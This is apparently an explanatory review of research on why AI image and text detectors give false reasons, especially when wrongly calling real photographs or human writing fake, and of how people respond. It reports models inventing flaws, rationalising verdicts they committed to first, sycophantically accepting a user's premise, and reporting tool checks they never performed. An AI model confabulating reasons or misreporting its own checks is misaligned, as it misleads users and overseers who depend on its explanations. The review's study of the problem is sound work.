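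The models in this test seldom called real photographs fake. GPT-4o did so for 5.8% of them, and the other six models for between 0.2% and 3.2%. The photographs came from COCO, a 2017 research collection that the models may have seen in training, so Yang and colleagues also took 100 new ones. Average accuracy fell from 98.99% to 98.29% on the new photographs, or about 12 errors in 700 verdicts if all seven models took part. Ordinary snapshots seem much less likely to be called fake than the smoky war photographs in NewsGuard's audit, where the detectors were wrong 13% of the time.

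### The 2026 challenge

*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest at the 2026 ACM Multimedia conference that tested verdicts and reasons together on a far larger scale. Teams classified 200,000 images, 90,000 of them real, and wrote two explanations for each, one for experts and one for non-experts. For a real image, the explanation had to point out details that support its authenticity, such as consistent lighting.

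The organisers measured detection by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses items of a given class or puts other items in it. They averaged the F1 scores for real and fake images. To score the evidence, they used a language model to extract the claims from a team's expert explanation and from a reference explanation. The model then checked what share of the team's claims the reference supported and what share of the reference's claims the team had included. The evidence score combines these two shares.

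All five finalists detected fakes well, with F1 scores from 0.92 to 0.95, but their evidence scores were only 0.34 to 0.42. Antvengers had the best detection but came second overall because its explanations matched the references less well than those of the winner, Pixel Sleuth. The finalist with the weakest detection had the second-best evidence score.

The language model compares the explanation with a reference text, not with the image, so a true observation that the reference omits counts as unsupported. An evidence score of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the claims were invented.

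People don't match each other closely on this measure either. For *XPlainVerse*, the paper on the dataset behind the contest, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) had five people independently describe the same ten fake images. Their explanations agreed with one another at an evidence score of 0.44. Ten images is a small sample, and the finalists had the advantage of training on explanations in the same style as the references. Still, the comparison suggests that 0.42 may be close to the highest score we could reasonably expect, and that the measure is too crude to count false reasons.

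The third-placed team's system shows more directly how a false accusation can come with reasons. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a detector that decides whether an image is real or fake and a vision-language model that then writes an explanation for that verdict. The language model has no part in the decision and doesn't check the detector's evidence.

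The team reports an accuracy of 0.9349 and F1 scores of 0.9261 for real images and 0.9418 for fakes. Since 90,000 of the images were real, these figures imply that the system missed about 4,700 fakes and called about 8,400 real images fake. The language model had to explain why each of those real images was fake. Its explanations can hardly have been right, though nobody has published a count of the flaws it named in them.

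### Newer models

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. XPlainVerse includes results for one newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. Both models classified and explained fake images without special training, and both had evidence scores of 0.17 or less. Gemini 3 Flash was much better at detection, with F1 scores of 72% to 75% against 51% to 59% for GPT-5 mini, but its reasons matched the references no better.

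These two models also helped to write the references, and for that they were given the original photograph, the fake, the editing instruction and a list of the differences. So Gemini 3 Flash can write the kind of explanation that scores well when it has this information. When it sees only the fake, its explanations overlap very little with the references. Some of the shortfall comes from fakes that it called real, so this score also mixes false reasons with missed fakes.

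Training on the dataset raised the scores, but mainly on fakes from generators included in the training data. On those, a small Qwen model reached a detection F1 of 94% and an evidence score of 0.37. On fakes from other generators, the scores were 33% and 0.22. Although the model was largely unable to identify these fakes, its explanations still sounded right, and their similarity in meaning to the references fell only from 0.70 to 0.65.

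*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested models including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on 50 authentic photographs of faces and 350 generated ones. In one test, GPT-5.2 saw a real and a generated face together and had to pick the fake, so every wrong choice labelled the real photograph fake. It was right 82.5% of the time on average and up to 97.9% for some generators.

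Salamon and colleagues also tested whether Gemini was detecting visible flaws or Google's invisible SynthID watermark. Its accuracy was 10% lower on watermarked images than on those without the watermark, so the watermark evidently wasn't helping. They infer that such models can detect structural flaws without relying on watermarks. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the flaws a model names are the ones it detected.

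To examine the reasons directly, they planned to check by hand each model's explanations for ten images, five of them authentic. Each model explained every image five times. The repetition is useful because a model that cites a different flaw in the same picture each time probably isn't basing its explanation on the picture. But five authentic faces are far too few to estimate how often a model invents evidence that a real face is fake.

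### Reasons for calling human writing machine-written

For writing, there is no equivalent of the original photograph to set beside the fake, so people have to judge the reasons directly. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked six language models whether texts came from a person or a language model, and why. Three of the co-authors, all undergraduates in computer science, then judged whether the explanations were accurate. They checked 100 texts by people and 100 by each of the models. These are the detailed results for the human texts:

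| Model | Human texts misclassified (of 100) | False explanations for these | False explanations for correctly classified texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 20 | 37 of 78 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 40 | 33 | 23 of 60 |
| Qwen2-72B | 31 | 24 | 19 of 69 |

GPT-4o misclassified the fewest human texts, but the students judged 20 of its 22 explanations for those mistakes to be false. Nearly half of its explanations were also false when it correctly recognised a human author.

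It isn't entirely clear whether GPT-4o called all 22 misclassified texts machine-written. Ji and colleagues ran one version of the test with two possible answers and another that added "undecided", which improved both the verdicts and the explanations. The caption above these figures refers to the version with three answers, but the paper discusses them among the results for two. If the caption is right, GPT-4o may have answered "undecided" for some of the 22 texts, whereas if the discussion is right, it called them all machine-written.

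The students agreed closely with each other, but they weren't independent of the research. In the three-answer version, they also knew who had written each text. People who know a verdict is wrong will probably judge the reasons for it more harshly, although the students did accept two of GPT-4o's 22.

A bigger complication is that the students may have counted accurate descriptions of a text as false. Their guidelines give the example of a model that calls a text machine-written because of its structured argument and impersonal tone. The students were told to mark that explanation as inaccurate because people can write this way too. But the text may well have both features, in which case the reason is weak evidence rather than a false statement about the text, and CHAIR has no category for weak evidence.

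Ji and colleagues divide the errors into three types. The most common is relying on inaccurate features, meaning vague, superficial or irrelevant ones. For example, one model labeled a book review beginning "The book were interesting" machine-written because of its grammatical mistakes, which are if anything more typical of people. In hallucinations, the model cites features that the text doesn't have. In incorrect reasoning, the model draws the wrong conclusion from a real feature. For example, one model wrote that a formal tone suggested a human author, then called the text machine-written because language models can imitate that tone.

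Hallucinations made up less than a fifth of each model's errors, though the paper describes them as a dominant source of error. Where both verdict and explanation were wrong, they accounted for 10.9% of the errors for GPT-4o, 18.9% for LLaMA and 9.9% for Qwen2. Nearly all the rest were inaccurate features. Where only the explanation was wrong, hallucinations made up between 2.2% and 6.3%. If GPT-4o's share was the same for human texts as for machine-written ones, only about two of its 20 false explanations cited something that wasn't there. The other 18 or so would have cited weak evidence, like the awkward phrasing ChatGPT cited in the Valve arbitration award.

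A hallucination about writing can sometimes be as easy to check as a claim that a hand in a photograph has six fingers. In one of the paper's examples, a model called a short passage on gravitational waves machine-written because it was repetitive, citing the "repeated mention" of "gravitational waves" and "breakthrough". The passage does mention gravitational waves twice, but "breakthrough" appears only once.

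GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen2 all date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often chatbots in late 2026 misjudge human writing. People outside the research team who don't know which verdicts were wrong would also need to repeat the judgments.

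## Why a detector states reasons it does not have

Each word that a vision-language model writes depends on the picture, the question and what the model has already written. The model can therefore name a flaw without first detecting one. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these false reasons, and more than one can apply to the same answer.

### The verdict comes first

If a chatbot's answer opens with "This image is AI-generated", the rest has to continue from that claim. In the writing that models learn from, such a sentence usually leads into a list of flaws, so that is the most likely continuation even if the picture has none. Jiang-Lin and colleagues required the verdict to come before the reasons in one of their two tasks.

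*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested this idea on a fact-checking model that can fill in a text in any order, by writing a wrong verdict into its answer and letting it write the justification. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one. The model rationalized the wrong verdict about half the time, using faulty logic in 37% of all cases and facts that weren't in the evidence in only 13%.

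That model's evidence was text, and models seem to correct themselves less when the evidence is an image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) planted one false statement about an image at the start of ten models' own reasoning, while the image was still available to them. On questions about natural scenes that the models could solve unaided, they recovered from the false statement 50% of the time, compared with 86% when the evidence was text. With a contentless sentence in the same place, accuracy was 94%. These questions weren't about authenticity, but a detector that starts by mistaking a palm for a sixth finger is also reasoning from a false statement about an image.

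Models are also slow to give up an answer that appears to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes language models that stuck with an earlier answer, but much less so when the researchers attributed it to a different model. This might help explain why Grok cited "edited Persian signs" when asked to reconsider its claim that a video from Tehran showed California, though nobody outside xAI can check that.

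*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that reason before deciding with detectors that decide first. The paper used a small vision-language model trained to spot photographs altered by Google's image editor Nano Banana. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model rates a random edited picture as more suspicious than a random authentic one, so guessing gives 50%.

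| What the model writes | AUC | Edited pictures caught | Authentic photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and location of the edit | 93.1% | 60.1% | 3.9% |
| Reasons, then verdict | 53.1% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| Verdict, then reasons | 87.2% | 28.0% | 1.7% |

The version in the bottom row was also trained with a penalty that put more weight on the verdict; without that penalty, its AUC was 65.3%. Even so, writing the reasons first clearly did harm, starting with the first claim. In the training examples, explanations always pointed to a region of an edited picture and never to a region of an authentic one. Once the model's first claim pointed to a region, its verdict was "edited" 96.5% of the time. When the researchers gave the model reasoning written for another picture, its verdict followed that reasoning on every image.

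Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the regions the model cited mattered to its false accusations. They took authentic photographs that the reasons-first version had called edited, erased the cited region, filled in the hole and asked again. The accusation disappeared in 67.6% of cases, compared with 36.6% when they erased a random region of the same shape. The model was often reacting to the region it cited, so its explanations were at least partly faithful, but they were false because nobody had edited anything there. The verdicts were also fragile, since erasing a random region reversed more than a third of them. All of these results come from one small model.

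In other cases, the conclusion matters more than the reasoning. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports a test on 50 everyday scenes with misleading inputs. When researchers gave a model sound reasoning and the answer it led to, the model got 30 right. With only the answer, it got 38 right and gave the suggested answer every time, even when that answer was wrong. With the reasoning but no answer, it got one right.

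These experiments make it fairly certain that text already in the answer can override what the picture shows. They don't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots. A chatbot may also reason in text that the user never sees, so the order of the visible answer doesn't show when the model reached its verdict.

### The question suggests the answer

Someone who asks "why is this fake?" has already said that it is fake, and only a list of flaws answers the question as asked. Vision-language models tend to accept the premise of such questions. *SpatiaLab* (2026) describes a model that, when asked why an object is leaning, answers that the surface is slippery, which nobody could tell from the image. Another answer was that an earthquake had tilted a shelf.

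Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user assumes in order to seem helpful, adds to this. Researchers commonly trace it to training that rewards answers people approve of. *Tone Matters* (2026) cites studies in which questions with a false assumption led vision-language models to endorse claims that the image contradicted. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which models gave up correct answers under pressure from the user and ignored the image.

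There is less evidence on questions about authenticity. Ji, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, asked four models about the same 1,000 real images, and varied what came before the question of whether each was real or fake. Their accuracy figures give these numbers of misjudged real images:

| What came before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA-CoT |
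|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 | 90 | 355 | 232 |
| A list of typical AI defects and of typical features of real images | 198 | 28 | 355 | 251 |
| A request to look for violations of common sense, such as extra fingers | 78 | 279 | 588 | 381 |
| A list of the subject's parts, to check for missing or misplaced ones | 187 | 268 | 703 | 248 |

Asking the models to look for violations of common sense roughly tripled GPT-4o mini's errors but nearly halved GPT-4o's, so the effect of the wording depends on the model. Some of the errors may be refusals to answer. Llama's first two rows are identical to three decimal places for generated images, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

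None of these prompts stated that the image was fake, and the researchers scored only the verdicts. Jiang-Lin and colleagues stated in their prompts that the image was fake and scored the reasons, but they used only images that really were fake.

For *AIGI-Holmes*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted bad explanations to train their detector against, so they gave large open models prompts that contradicted the truth about each image. If a photograph was authentic, the prompt asked for evidence that it was fake. They did this for tens of thousands of images, so models evidently will argue the wrong side when asked. The dataset doesn't measure how often a chatbot does so for an ordinary user who is merely suspicious.

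A model's tendency to defer to a user is also separate from its tendency to rely on its own earlier text. When Lyu and colleagues moved their false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt, some models recovered more often and others less often.

### Training on reasons written to fit a label

Developers usually know which of their training images came from a generator, but they don't know what is visibly wrong with each one, and having people identify the flaws is slow. Many therefore show a stronger model the image and its label, ask for reasons, and train their own detector to reproduce them. *ThinkFake* included the true label in the prompt "to reduce hallucinations" and kept 638 of the resulting examples. The label makes an example much less likely to argue for the wrong verdict, but it doesn't ensure that the flaws described in the example exist. *Measuring and Mitigating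 Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns of misleading explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers".

The new detector receives the image without the label, and training rewards it for matching the wording of the stronger model's explanation. When it can't detect the flaw described there, it can still improve its score by learning which flaws appear most often in such explanations. It then learns to imitate accusations without learning to find evidence for them.

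In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these reasons were valid. They told Gemini 3 Pro which images were fake and had it propose specific flaws, about 2.4 per image. Three people reviewed each flaw, and at least two of them accepted it in 75% of cases. The rejected flaws included normal hands described as defective and "smooth skin", which is also common in retouched photographs. So the reviewers rejected about a quarter of the reasons, even though every image was fake and Gemini had been told so.

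Deng and colleagues also tested whether the bad reasons cause false accusations. They trained one version of their detector on all the proposed flaws and another on only the accepted ones, with the reasoning rewritten to match. The first version called 16.4% of 2,000 new real images fake, and the second called 11.7% fake. The second version also caught slightly fewer fakes, 90.4% instead of 91.6%, so part of the improvement may come from calling fewer images fake overall. Still, this is the most direct evidence that bad explanations in training lead to false accusations.

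Nguyen and colleagues found no such benefit. They had a second model remove reasons it couldn't confirm in the image. With this filter, the detector wrongly flagged 16.9% of authentic photographs, compared with 16.5% without it. This is a weak test, since both versions were barely better than guessing. Human reviewers also still rated 17.8% of the explanations left after filtering unacceptable, mostly for overly specific claims about texture, light, perspective or boundaries.

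Some detectors seem to repeat stock explanations. In five of six examples that Deng and colleagues show, a detector called FakeVLM produced the same sentence about "underlying characteristic inconsistencies". Explanations from another, FakeShield, always cited problems with light and shadows, even where a person would see nothing wrong. Deng and colleagues chose these examples to promote a competing detector, and all six images were fake, so the examples don't measure how often this happens.

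Training can also teach a model to report checks without carrying them out. *ThinkFake*'s reasoning includes a step named "Auxiliary Tool Inspection", and its training rewards the model for predicting the results three other detectors would give.

### Longer answers and stock phrases

As an answer grows, the model has more of its own text to continue, and the picture may count for less. One can measure the picture's influence on a word by comparing the word's probability, p, with and without the picture:

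influence = log p(word, given the picture and the text so far) − log p(word, given only the text so far)

Suppose a detector has written "The lighting is" and gives "inconsistent" a probability of 0.30 as the next word with the picture and 0.29 without it. The picture's influence is about 0.03, so the phrase has almost nothing to do with this picture. If the detector instead misread a bulging palm, and this raised the probability of "six" before "fingers" from 0.02 to 0.20, the influence would be about 2.3. The claim would still be false, but it would be based on something in the picture.

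Zhang and colleagues argue that the picture influences the answer less as the answer gets longer, which produces generic claims such as "inconsistent lighting". They cite a 2024 study by Favero and colleagues, which found that this loss of influence correlates strongly with hallucination. Zhang and colleagues also reduced hallucination by favouring words that became more likely when the language model received the detector's map of suspicious regions. That result fits their explanation, but they applied the correction at every word, so it doesn't show that false claims increase with length.

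Long answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's in Jiang-Lin and colleagues' test, would contain more errors even without fading influence. If every claim has a 30% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with two claims has a 51% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with six has an 88% chance. Fading influence would also make the sixth claim more likely to be false than the first.

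Models make mistakes in very short answers too. When Jiang-Lin and colleagues asked true-or-false questions about fake images, such as whether a particular artifact was present, GPT-5 answered 63% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 54%, where guessing gives 50%. A true-or-false answer has hardly any text to outweigh the image, so these models were often just bad at perceiving the flaws. Of the proposed causes, the effect of length has the least direct evidence from work on detectors.

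### Shortcuts that the explanation hides

A detector may react to something that nobody would accept as evidence, as DIRE did with file formats. An explanation in words then has to be based on something else. *AuthGuard* (2025) notes that natural language can't describe some of the subtle statistical differences between real and fake images. Bad hands and odd shadows are easy to describe, so the explanation is likely to mention those instead.

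It is easy to build a detector that depends on compression by accident. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes training one to find fake photographs in product reviews. The detector scored 0.9999 on new images from the same collection, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.7254 after the fakes were re-encoded. The scores of five publicly available detectors changed by at most 0.07 in the same comparison, so not every detector depends on compression this heavily.

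Other shortcuts come from the generator. Many AI editing tools compress the whole picture into a compact code and rebuild it, which weakens fine detail even in parts that were not meant to change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that leading detectors, including commercial ones, rely on this trace. When the researchers restored the original background but kept the generated part, detection fell toward chance.

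To separate the trace from the edit, Nguyen and colleagues made two hybrids from each of 630 edited photographs. The first kept the editor's version of the whole picture but undid the edit, and the second pasted the edit into the untouched original. Their verdict-and-location model told the first hybrid from the original photograph with an AUC of 69.9%, and the second with an AUC of 63.8%. TruFor, a forensic detector that they trained on the same kind of data, scored 82.4% and 71.9%. Both detectors were better at spotting a picture with no edit left in it than one that contained the entire edit. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't establish whether the trace is Google's SynthID watermark, a side effect of rebuilding the picture, or both.

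So their reasons-first model depended on the regions it cited and was barely better than guessing, while the more accurate detectors got much of their accuracy from a trace spread over the whole picture. The verdict-and-location model marked the entire image in 65% of the edited pictures it caught. That is accurate in a way, but it gives a user nothing to check. If a developer required the model to describe a visible flaw instead, the description could easily be wrong.

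Text detectors also use shortcuts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 30 features of writing and calculated how much each feature contributed to a verdict. The detectors did well on texts like those in their training data, but much worse on unfamiliar kinds. The most influential features also differed markedly between two collections, one with human writing largely from fiction and the other with material from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Some of the most useful features were sensitive to formatting and length. If a detector flags an essay partly because of its length and a teacher then objects to its "machine-like phrasing", the teacher is giving a reason the detector may not have used.

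The evidence that detectors use shortcuts is stronger than the evidence for any other cause here. When one model decides and another explains, as in the MSU team's system, the explanation can easily miss the shortcut because the second model has no access to the basis for the first model's verdict. This is harder to show for a chatbot that does both, because the flaws it names may also have influenced its verdict.

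### Authentic photographs, and how to separate the causes

Whatever makes a detector give false reasons, its explanations will look worse on authentic content, because an authentic photograph has no true sign of AI generation to cite. Suppose a detector cites "inconsistent lighting" whenever it calls an image fake, and 30% of fakes do have inconsistent lighting. The claim is then false for 70% of the fakes and for every authentic photograph with normal lighting, even though the detector behaved the same way each time.

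Leading questions should cause more errors on authentic pictures, because "Why is this fake?" pushes a model toward the right verdict on a fake and the wrong one on a photograph. Training on bad explanations should do the same, and Deng and colleagues' experiment supports this. A detector that uses a trace as a shortcut is more likely to misjudge authentic pictures that happen to share that trace, for instance because somebody compressed them or ran them through an AI editor.

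Giving the verdict before the reasons and writing long answers should both lead a model to state false reasons, whether the image is a fake or a real photograph. With a real photograph, they would mostly add false details to a verdict that was already wrong. But if a model writes its reasons first, one false claim at the start can cause it to call the photograph fake.

An experiment to tell these causes apart could start with new photographs whose origin is certain and change one thing at a time:

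| Change | Result that would point to a cause |
|---|---|
| Write "this is fake" into the model's own answer, with a neutral question from the user | More invented flaws: the verdict shapes the reasons |
| Ask "why is this fake?" instead of "is this real?" | More invented flaws: the question shapes them |
| Train two copies of a detector, one on checked explanations and one on unchecked ones | More invented flaws from the unchecked copy: training teaches them |
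| Ask for ten flaws and check them in order | A rising share of false claims: the picture's influence fades |
| Re-save the photograph without visible changes | A new verdict with reasons that never mention the file: the words hide a shortcut |

Outsiders usually can't write into a commercial chatbot's reasoning, but they can misstate its answer when they reply. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had language models choose between two responses, then calmly credited them with the choice they hadn't made, credited them correctly but urged them to reconsider, or did neither. An outsider could adapt this to photographs by waiting until a chatbot calls a picture real, then thanking it for calling the picture fake and asking what gave it away. The chatbot might accept the false credit out of deference to the user, though, so this would separate the two causes less clearly than editing the model's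 own text.

In all these tests, the people who check the reported flaws shouldn't know which version of the question or detector produced them. Asking the model the same question about a different photograph would also help. If it again reports "inconsistent lighting" and "unnatural skin" for a well-lit picture of a bicycle, it probably didn't base those claims on either photograph.

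## Experiments on how people respond to false evidence

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether invented reasons make a false accusation more convincing. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing people authentic photographs or human writing with a wrong verdict of "fake", telling half of them about a made-up flaw, and comparing how many people in each group believed the verdict. The existing evidence is indirect because researchers have tested wrong verdicts about real faces and videos without giving reasons, and false reasons about news headlines without pictures.

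Studies of detectors' explanations tend to leave out the detectors' mistakes. In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three computer vision experts rated explanations for ten images. All ten were fakes that the detector had classified correctly, because the researchers wanted to measure only the quality of the explanations. *LayLens* (2025) reports that its tool, which rewrites a detector's findings in plain language, reduced users' mental effort and raised their confidence, though higher confidence helps only if the explanation is right.

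### Real faces and videos wrongly called fake

The closest existing experiment is in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real, and asked which were synthetic. Each face came with a "prediction", which some participants were told came from an AI system and others were told came from a person. The researchers had made up the predictions and gave no reasons for them. Half were wrong, so every participant saw 20 real faces labelled synthetic.

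On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But people who judge most faces correctly would agree with more correct predictions than wrong ones even if they ignored the guidance. In an earlier study without guidance, which Pearson and colleagues use as a baseline, people judged 67% of faces correctly. At that accuracy, someone who ignored the predictions would agree with 26.8 of the correct ones and 13.2 of the wrong ones. Participants who saw the predictions agreed with about 3.5 more correct ones and 4.1 more wrong ones than that, which suggests that they couldn't tell which to trust.

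Participants agreed slightly more often with wrong predictions attributed to AI than with those attributed to a person (17.9 against 16.7), but overall the source made no significant difference. Participants who said they always used the guidance were less accurate than the rest. The agreement counts combine real faces labelled synthetic with synthetic faces labelled real, so they don't measure agreement with false accusations alone.

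A detector can improve people's average accuracy and still mislead them about particular items. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with videos in which people alone were right 66% of the time and the leading detection model was right 65% of the time. People who could revise their answers after seeing the model's estimate reached 73%. That average doesn't show how people judged the real videos that the model rated as fake.

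Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested false accusations separately in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In one experiment, Americans watched a video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw an unedited recording of an actor, but were first warned falsely that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The warning gave no reasons and didn't mention an AI detector.

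Participants then rated whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The average was 0.97 after the false warning and −0.18 after a general reminder that deepfakes exist, a large difference of 0.83 standard deviations. People who received no warning averaged 0.33, so the false warning raised suspicion by only 0.64 points compared with no warning.

In a later experiment, British participants watched an actor playing a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The false warning made almost no difference to their ratings, which averaged −0.39 with the warning and −0.60 without it. It is hard to say why the results of the two experiments differ, because they used different videos, countries and comparison groups, and each group had only about 40 to 60 people.

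Surprisingly, the general reminder also lowered ratings of the official's guilt. On the same scale, participants who watched the real bribery video without a warning rated the official's guilt at 2.18, compared with 1.49 after the reminder and 1.29 after the false warning. The difference between the last two ratings could easily be due to chance. A guilty politician might therefore benefit almost as much from people remembering that deepfakes exist as from someone calling the recording fake.

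*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested "AI-generated" labels on news posts, including some wrongly placed on human-made images. Participants judged whether each post's claim was true. For posts with human-made images, accuracy didn't differ significantly between people who saw wrong labels and people who saw only correct ones. The averages did move in the direction expected if people relied on the labels, and the study had few such posts.

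People call many real pictures fake even without a detector. In an evaluation by Narang and colleagues, participants judged real images to be manipulated 32.7% of the time. They knew that some of the images were fake, which probably made them more suspicious than usual, but people who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real are suspicious too.

### What reasons add to a wrong verdict

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of an AI system's reasons from the effect of its verdict. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated written statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). About half rated news headlines and the others rated trivia. Participants then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is false" or "This is true", while others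 also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

A true headline that the AI system calls false is the closest equivalent to a real photograph called fake. In the paper's regression, the wrong verdict lowered belief in such headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. For false headlines that the system called true, the verdict raised belief by 0.71 points and the explanation by another 0.32.

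The two figures for true headlines may be interaction terms, which have to be added to the figures for false headlines to get the full effect. In that case, the wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point and the explanation lowered it by another 0.4. On either reading, the verdict caused most of the drop and the explanation caused the rest.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they hadn't planned this comparison. If participants were often right to begin with, honest explanations often told them what they already thought and left little to change, which would account for the difference more simply than the persuasive power of lies.

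The explanations were also better than a random sample of GPT-3's output, because the researchers generated several for each statement, kept the most relevant and least repetitive, and checked them by hand. At least one trivia item still seems to have its labels reversed, though this doesn't affect the results for headlines. The paper's example of a true statement is that an aeroplane's black box is black, and its "deceptive" explanation is that the box is bright orange, which is the real colour of flight recorders.

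Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people question their first answer, made no significant difference to how far wrong verdicts misled them. When the reasons given for a verdict didn't support it, people believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, but the bad logic had no significant effect on belief in true headlines called false.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested ChatGPT's explanations against other kinds of help. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The table gives the participants' accuracy, divided by whether ChatGPT's own verdict on the claim was correct:

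| What participants saw with the claim | ChatGPT correct | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read nothing (35% against 49%). They often wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. But no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict itself may account for some of the difference.

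These figures also show how reliable a system has to be before its explanations help more than reading the sources does. Let a be the share of its verdicts that are correct. Explanations give better results when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a),

which means when a is above about 0.70. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, and the two groups did about equally well overall, at 74% and 73%. The people with explanations needed one minute per claim, while the people with passages needed two and a half.

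A detector's accusations can easily be correct less than 70% of the time. In the earlier example where 5% of images were fake, 90 of 185 accusations were correct, or 49%. If people treated those accusations as Si and colleagues' participants treated ChatGPT, they would be correct about 60% of the time with explanations and 66% with sources to read. These numbers are only an illustration, since judging claims about Neptune's moons is a different task from judging a photograph.

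### When the evidence is one click away

Explanations did less harm when people could easily check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation that quoted or summarised the evidence, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage restated in words. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the screen, and chose either to use the AI system's prediction or to do more research.

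Participants accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they saw the explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw the explanation of uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw neither. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI system. The study could have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium one.

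Warren and colleagues' result is compatible with Si and colleagues' because the studies made different comparisons. Si and colleagues compared explanations with no help at all, while Warren and colleagues compared them with a verdict alone, so any harm from the verdict itself would have affected every group in the Warren study. Warren and colleagues' result differs from Danry and colleagues' finding that reasons made wrong verdicts more persuasive. The most likely cause is that Danry and colleagues gave people nothing to check the reasons against, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

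Access to evidence helps only if people read it. In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Si and colleagues gave participants ten passages averaging 188 words each. Adding these to a wrong explanation raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues' participants could also choose to do more research, which let them express doubt without deciding whether the claim was true.

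Even so, explanations made people check less. Of the participants who saw only the verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw explanations. Some participants also treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, although Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources.

If people respond to chatbots as they did in these experiments, an invented search result should mislead more of them than an invented sixth finger. Users can count the fingers in the photograph in front of them, but they have to look elsewhere to check a claim like "no match found at Reuters."

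### Counterarguments

Another remedy is to show people reasons against the verdict. In Si and colleagues' experiment, seeing ChatGPT's arguments for both sides raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong. It lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right, because they had to choose between two plausible arguments. Overall, participants who saw both arguments did no better than those who read the Wikipedia passages.

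Asking a system to argue both sides of a claim also makes it more likely to invent evidence. One false claim in the experiment was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT wrote "third" when it had to argue that the claim was true. The same risk arises when a chatbot must argue that an authentic photograph is fake.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose fictional patients, then showed them an AI system's diagnosis and let them change their own. The doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. The study also tested laypeople answering science questions. Showing participants reasons against the system's answer only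 when their trust was high, and reasons for it when their trust was low, reduced both kinds of mistake by up to 38% across the two groups.

The doctors learned the right answer after every case and then rated their trust. People who ask a chatbot about a photograph rarely find out whether its answer was right, so their trust may stay high for longer.

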